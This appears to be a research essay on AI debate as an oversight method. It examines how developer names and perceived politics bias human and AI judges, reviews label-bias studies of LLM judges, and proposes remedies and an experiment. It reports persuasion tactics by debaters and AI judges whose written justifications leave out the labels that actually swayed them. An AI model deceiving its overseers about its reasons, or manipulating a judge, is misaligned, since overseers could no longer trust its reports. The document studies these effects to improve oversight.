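Such attacks may be rare unless training rewards them. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models look for persuasion techniques in their debate transcripts. The debaters mostly presented conflicting evidence, which both models found in 67% of cases, and rarely tried to build rapport or appeal to emotion. But these debaters were following written instructions and had not been trained to win debates.

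### How large a penalty would change the verdict

How often discounting would change a verdict depends on how close the debate is. Suppose that two different models debate, and that a judge picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(q − d)).

Here q is the advantage that the first debater's arguments give it, and d is how much more the judge marks down the first debater for its name than its opponent. Both are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, so zero means an even chance. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

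| Argument advantage (q) | No label penalty | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (evenly matched) | 50% | 38% | 27% |
| 0.8 (clearly better) | 69% | 57% | 45% |
| 3 (overwhelming) | 95% | 92% | 88% |

If the first debater's better arguments give it an advantage of 0.8, it wins 69% of the time when the judge ignores the names. A label penalty of 0.5 lowers this to 57%, and a penalty of 1.0 lowers it to 45%. That larger penalty lowers an overwhelming favourite's win rate by only 7 points, because few of its debates are close enough for the names to change the verdict.

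DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment gives a very rough idea of what penalty is plausible. Their stronger warning had an effect of 0.223 standard deviations on belief change. Multiplying this by π/√3 (about 1.81), a common way to convert such an effect into log-odds, gives 0.40. A penalty of 0.5 is therefore not absurdly large, but a company's name alone is a much weaker signal of bias than an explicit warning, and their participants heard no opposing debater.

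Many debates on questions of value may not be close, because the judge already favors one side. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 debates, the AI judge gave the same answer to a question in about 85% of its verdicts on average, even though the models arguing each side changed. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge's prior view played a substantial part. A Republican who firmly opposes more immigration may likewise rule for restriction no matter which company's model argues for it. The company names would matter more to an undecided judge.

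### AI judges and the names of authors

Researchers know more about how labels affect AI judges, because a model can rate the same text thousands of times without remembering it. The largest test on political subjects is *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025). Four models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. In one condition it was told nothing about the author, and in the others it was told that the author was, for example, a person from China, a person from the United States or a particular AI model.

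The models' average agreement with one another's statements was above 90% when no author was named, but it fell when the statements were attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek's agreement dropped by 6.2 percentage points across all topics, and by much more on politics and international relations, as the table shows.

| Model giving the rating | Change when the author was "a person from China", politics and international relations | Change when the author was "an LLM", all topics |
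|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points | −0.5 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 | −0.3 |
| Mistral | −4.5 (not significant) | −0.9 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | −2.6 | +0.6 |

In Germani and Spitale's study, learning that an AI wrote a statement made hardly any difference to how it was judged. The writer's nationality mattered far more, mainly on topics where it suggested a political position. The study did not test party labels, but a label such as "a model from a liberal company" might have a similar effect on a question such as immigration.

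In one of their examples, DeepSeek's model gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", with the explanation that a Chinese author should follow Beijing's position. Grok 2 gave a call for universal public health care 95% agreement when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from an American, because the proposal did not match the American system. The researchers think the models work out what view to expect from the author and judge the statement by that view.

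When sides are assigned at random, a judge that discounted debaters for their perceived politics would mark down a liberal-seeming debater for defending immigration restrictions, because it would expect that debater to oppose them. This would be a mistake, since the debater didn't choose its side. Each debater has to argue against its perceived politics about half the time, so the mistake could affect many debates.

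The models that Germani and Spitale tested are now old, but names also affect the scores that newer models give. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. He changed only the file name, to suggest that the text came from "Sergey", "Chen", "ChatGPT" or "Claude". An AI's name lowered the average score given by GPT by 0.09 points and by Gemini by 0.20, but raised the average given by Claude by 0.12, compared with a human name or none.

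The effects on some documents were much larger than these averages. Claude scored one document 0.56 points lower under its own name than under its rivals' names, and another 0.75 points higher. These differences are substantial because the models used less than half of the scale. Popov repeated the test with 90 AI-written texts and again found that the effect of a label varied from text to text. An organiser who found no average effect across hundreds of debates could therefore miss a bias that had changed the result of a particular debate.

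Names may also affect a choice between two texts more than they affect scores. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had three models compare blog posts labelled with the true model's name, a false one or none. Claude Sonnet 4 picked its own posts as the best 47% of the time without names, 60% with the true names, and 18% when its posts carried Gemini's name. Across the experiment, labels shifted choices by up to 50 points but detailed quality ratings by no more than 12. The experiment used only 30 posts on 10 subjects, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a debate verdict is a choice, and when two debaters are close, a small change in how a judge scores them can reverse it.

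The company that made the judge can also affect the verdict. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that the most common pattern was for models to raise their scores for work labelled as their own and lower them for work labelled as another's, regardless of who had produced it. If Claude judged the immigration debate, it might favour the Anthropic debater for reasons unrelated to politics. A judge from a third company would avoid this problem.

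Organisers could not rely on an AI judge's explanation to reveal the bias. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that labels for a text's author or date shifted models' verdicts, but none of the models' written justifications mentioned the label as a reason. DeepSeek's explanations about Taiwan did mention the author's nationality, so a model's stated reasons do reveal some biases. Swapping the debaters' names and running the judge again is a more dependable check.

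Some researchers give an AI judge a political identity so that it can stand in for a person. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) did this with simulated jurors, using 20 models and 432,000 decisions in criminal cases. The jurors were generally harsher towards defendants with the opposite background to their own and more lenient towards those who shared it. This suggests that AI judges with partisan identities might reproduce partisan discounting, although a defendant's background may seem relevant to a case in a way that a debater's developer is not relevant to a debate.

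### Four possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to hide the debaters' names from the judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the ideal judge of an AI debate as someone with neutral prior beliefs who does not know which side the untrusted model favours. Support for hiding identities also comes from experiments in which AI models revise their answers after reading one another's. In a standard version, each answer is labelled as the model's own or a peer's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured how much more often a model adopted a peer's answer than kept its own when the two disagreed. For one model on a test of general knowledge, the margin was 61 percentage points with the labels and 2 points without them. The labels were not political, but the experiment shows that hiding an answer's source can almost eliminate the source's influence.

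Hiding the models' names would not hide a slant in the text. A model could argue for restricting immigration and still write "undocumented" where most advocates of restriction would write "illegal", and a Republican might conclude that it was liberal. AI judges may also recognise a writer's style. When Popov removed the names from AI-written texts, GPT and Gemini still scored texts from their own families 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than expected from each writer's quality and each judge's strictness, while Claude scored its own 0.28 points lower. The organisers would also need to hide the names from the debaters, since a debater that knew its opponent's developer could tell the judge.

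Hiding names also has a drawback, because a debater's record of slanted reporting can help the judge decide whether to trust a citation she cannot check. She needs the name less than she would with a single adviser, since the opponent can challenge the citation. The organisers could reveal the names after the verdict so that anyone could investigate a debater's claims.

When one model argues both sides of a debate, the debaters have the same name and a similar style. This works well if judges penalize the model equally whichever side it argues. But a judge who believes that OpenAI's models are liberal might discount one copy's case for immigration as predictable and find the other copy's case against it unusually convincing. The model may also argue more persuasively for the side it leans toward, and both copies are likely to miss the same facts. This method also can't be used to compare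 models from different companies.

Panels balanced by party would help most if the two parties had opposite reactions to a name. Suppose a debater has an argument advantage of 0.8, and Republicans penalise its name by 0.5 while Democrats favour it by the same amount. It would win 57% of Republican votes and 79% of Democratic ones, for an average of 68%, compared with 69% without names. If only Republicans reacted, the average would be 63%, so the panel would remove about half of the bias. If both parties penalised the name equally, balancing the panel would remove none of it. Americans of both parties see most models' answers as left-leaning, so their reactions are quite likely to be partly shared.

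No one seems to have tested a party-balanced panel of judges in an AI debate, but experiments with other panels suggest that the judges should vote without conferring. When Carro and colleagues (2026) combined human judges' verdicts by majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. A lone Democrat or Republican might also give way to the majority, and the panel would then lose its balance.

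Organisers could give neutrality prompts to the debaters or to the judge. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's respondents saw less slant in ordinary answers when the model had been given such a prompt, but a debater has to take a side. Organisers could instead ask it to avoid partisan vocabulary and rely on evidence that both parties would accept. This might make the debater's own lean less noticeable, but it could also keep conservative or liberal judges from hearing the moral arguments they find most important.

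Telling an AI judge to be fair may not remove its bias. Carro and colleagues instructed their judge in the 2025 debates to remain objective, and it still favoured whichever debater spoke second. They did not run the debates without the instruction, so it may still have reduced the bias. A press release on idw, a science news service, about Germani and Spitale's research recommends having the model score evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments separately. Saraf and colleagues found that detailed ratings moved less than overall choices, which gives this approach some support but does not test it directly.

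Hiding the names has the best evidence of the four remedies and takes the least effort. Using one model for both sides is a sensible addition when the aim is to find the better answer rather than the better model. Even with names hidden, judges of different parties may react differently to the slant they see in the text, and balanced panels address this.

### An experiment to test it

Researchers could measure discounting by keeping the debate transcripts fixed and changing only the debaters' names. One undisclosed model would write both sides of debates on several contested questions. Each question would have two versions, one with a stronger case for the liberal answer and one with a stronger case for the conservative answer. Raters from both parties would confirm which case is stronger in each version without seeing any names.

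Republican and Democratic judges would then each read one debate. In some debates, one debater would be labeled with a real developer's name and the other as "another AI model". In the rest, neither would be named. The developer's name would appear equally often on each side of the question, and on the stronger and the weaker case. The researchers would tell all judges that the sides had been assigned at random. Judges would say who argued better and, separately, what they now believed about the question. Finally, they would say which way they thought each debater leaned politically and whether they thought it had chosen its side. Afterwards, the researchers would tell them that the labels were not genuine.

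| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Verdicts depend on the quality of the arguments, and names make no difference | Judges do not discount a named debater, or the effect is too small to detect |
| A name costs the debater votes equally among Republicans and Democrats | The developer has a poor general reputation, or both parties object to its perceived politics |
| A name costs votes in one party, whichever side the debater argues | Judges discount the speaker for its perceived politics |
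| A name costs votes in one party only when the debater argues the side they think it favours | Judges treat an assigned position as the debater's own, or expect it to be less careful with the facts on that side |
| A name costs votes in one party only when the debater argues the other side | Judges suspect half-hearted advocacy, or penalise a debater for an unexpected position |

The closing questions would help choose between explanations listed in the same row. For example, judges who said that the debater had chosen its side would probably have ignored the fact that sides were assigned at random. The test of argument quality is equally important. If judges in both parties usually picked the stronger case even when it was presented under a name they disliked, discounting would be real but would seldom decide a debate.

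Such an experiment would need many judges. Suppose that a name carries a penalty of 0.5 among Republicans and none among Democrats, and that the named debater has an argument advantage of 0.8. The name would then lower its share of Republican votes by 11.6 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the parties at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

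7.84 × 0.886 / 0.1155² ≈ 520

judges in each of four groups: Republicans and Democrats, with and without the name. The 0.886 is the sum of p(1 − p) across the groups, where p is the chance of a vote for the debater. That comes to about 2,100 people for one developer, far more than the 68 in Rahman and colleagues' experiment or the 507 in Carro and colleagues'. Putting two rival names in each debate and exchanging them would produce a larger contrast and so require fewer judges, but it would not show which of the two names was responsible.

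AI judges could read the same transcripts cheaply (Popov paid about $36 for his first 10,944 scores), but their verdicts would be a poor substitute for people's. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o each human judge's beliefs, politics and background, it agreed with that person's verdict after a debate only 66% of the time, slightly less often than without that information.
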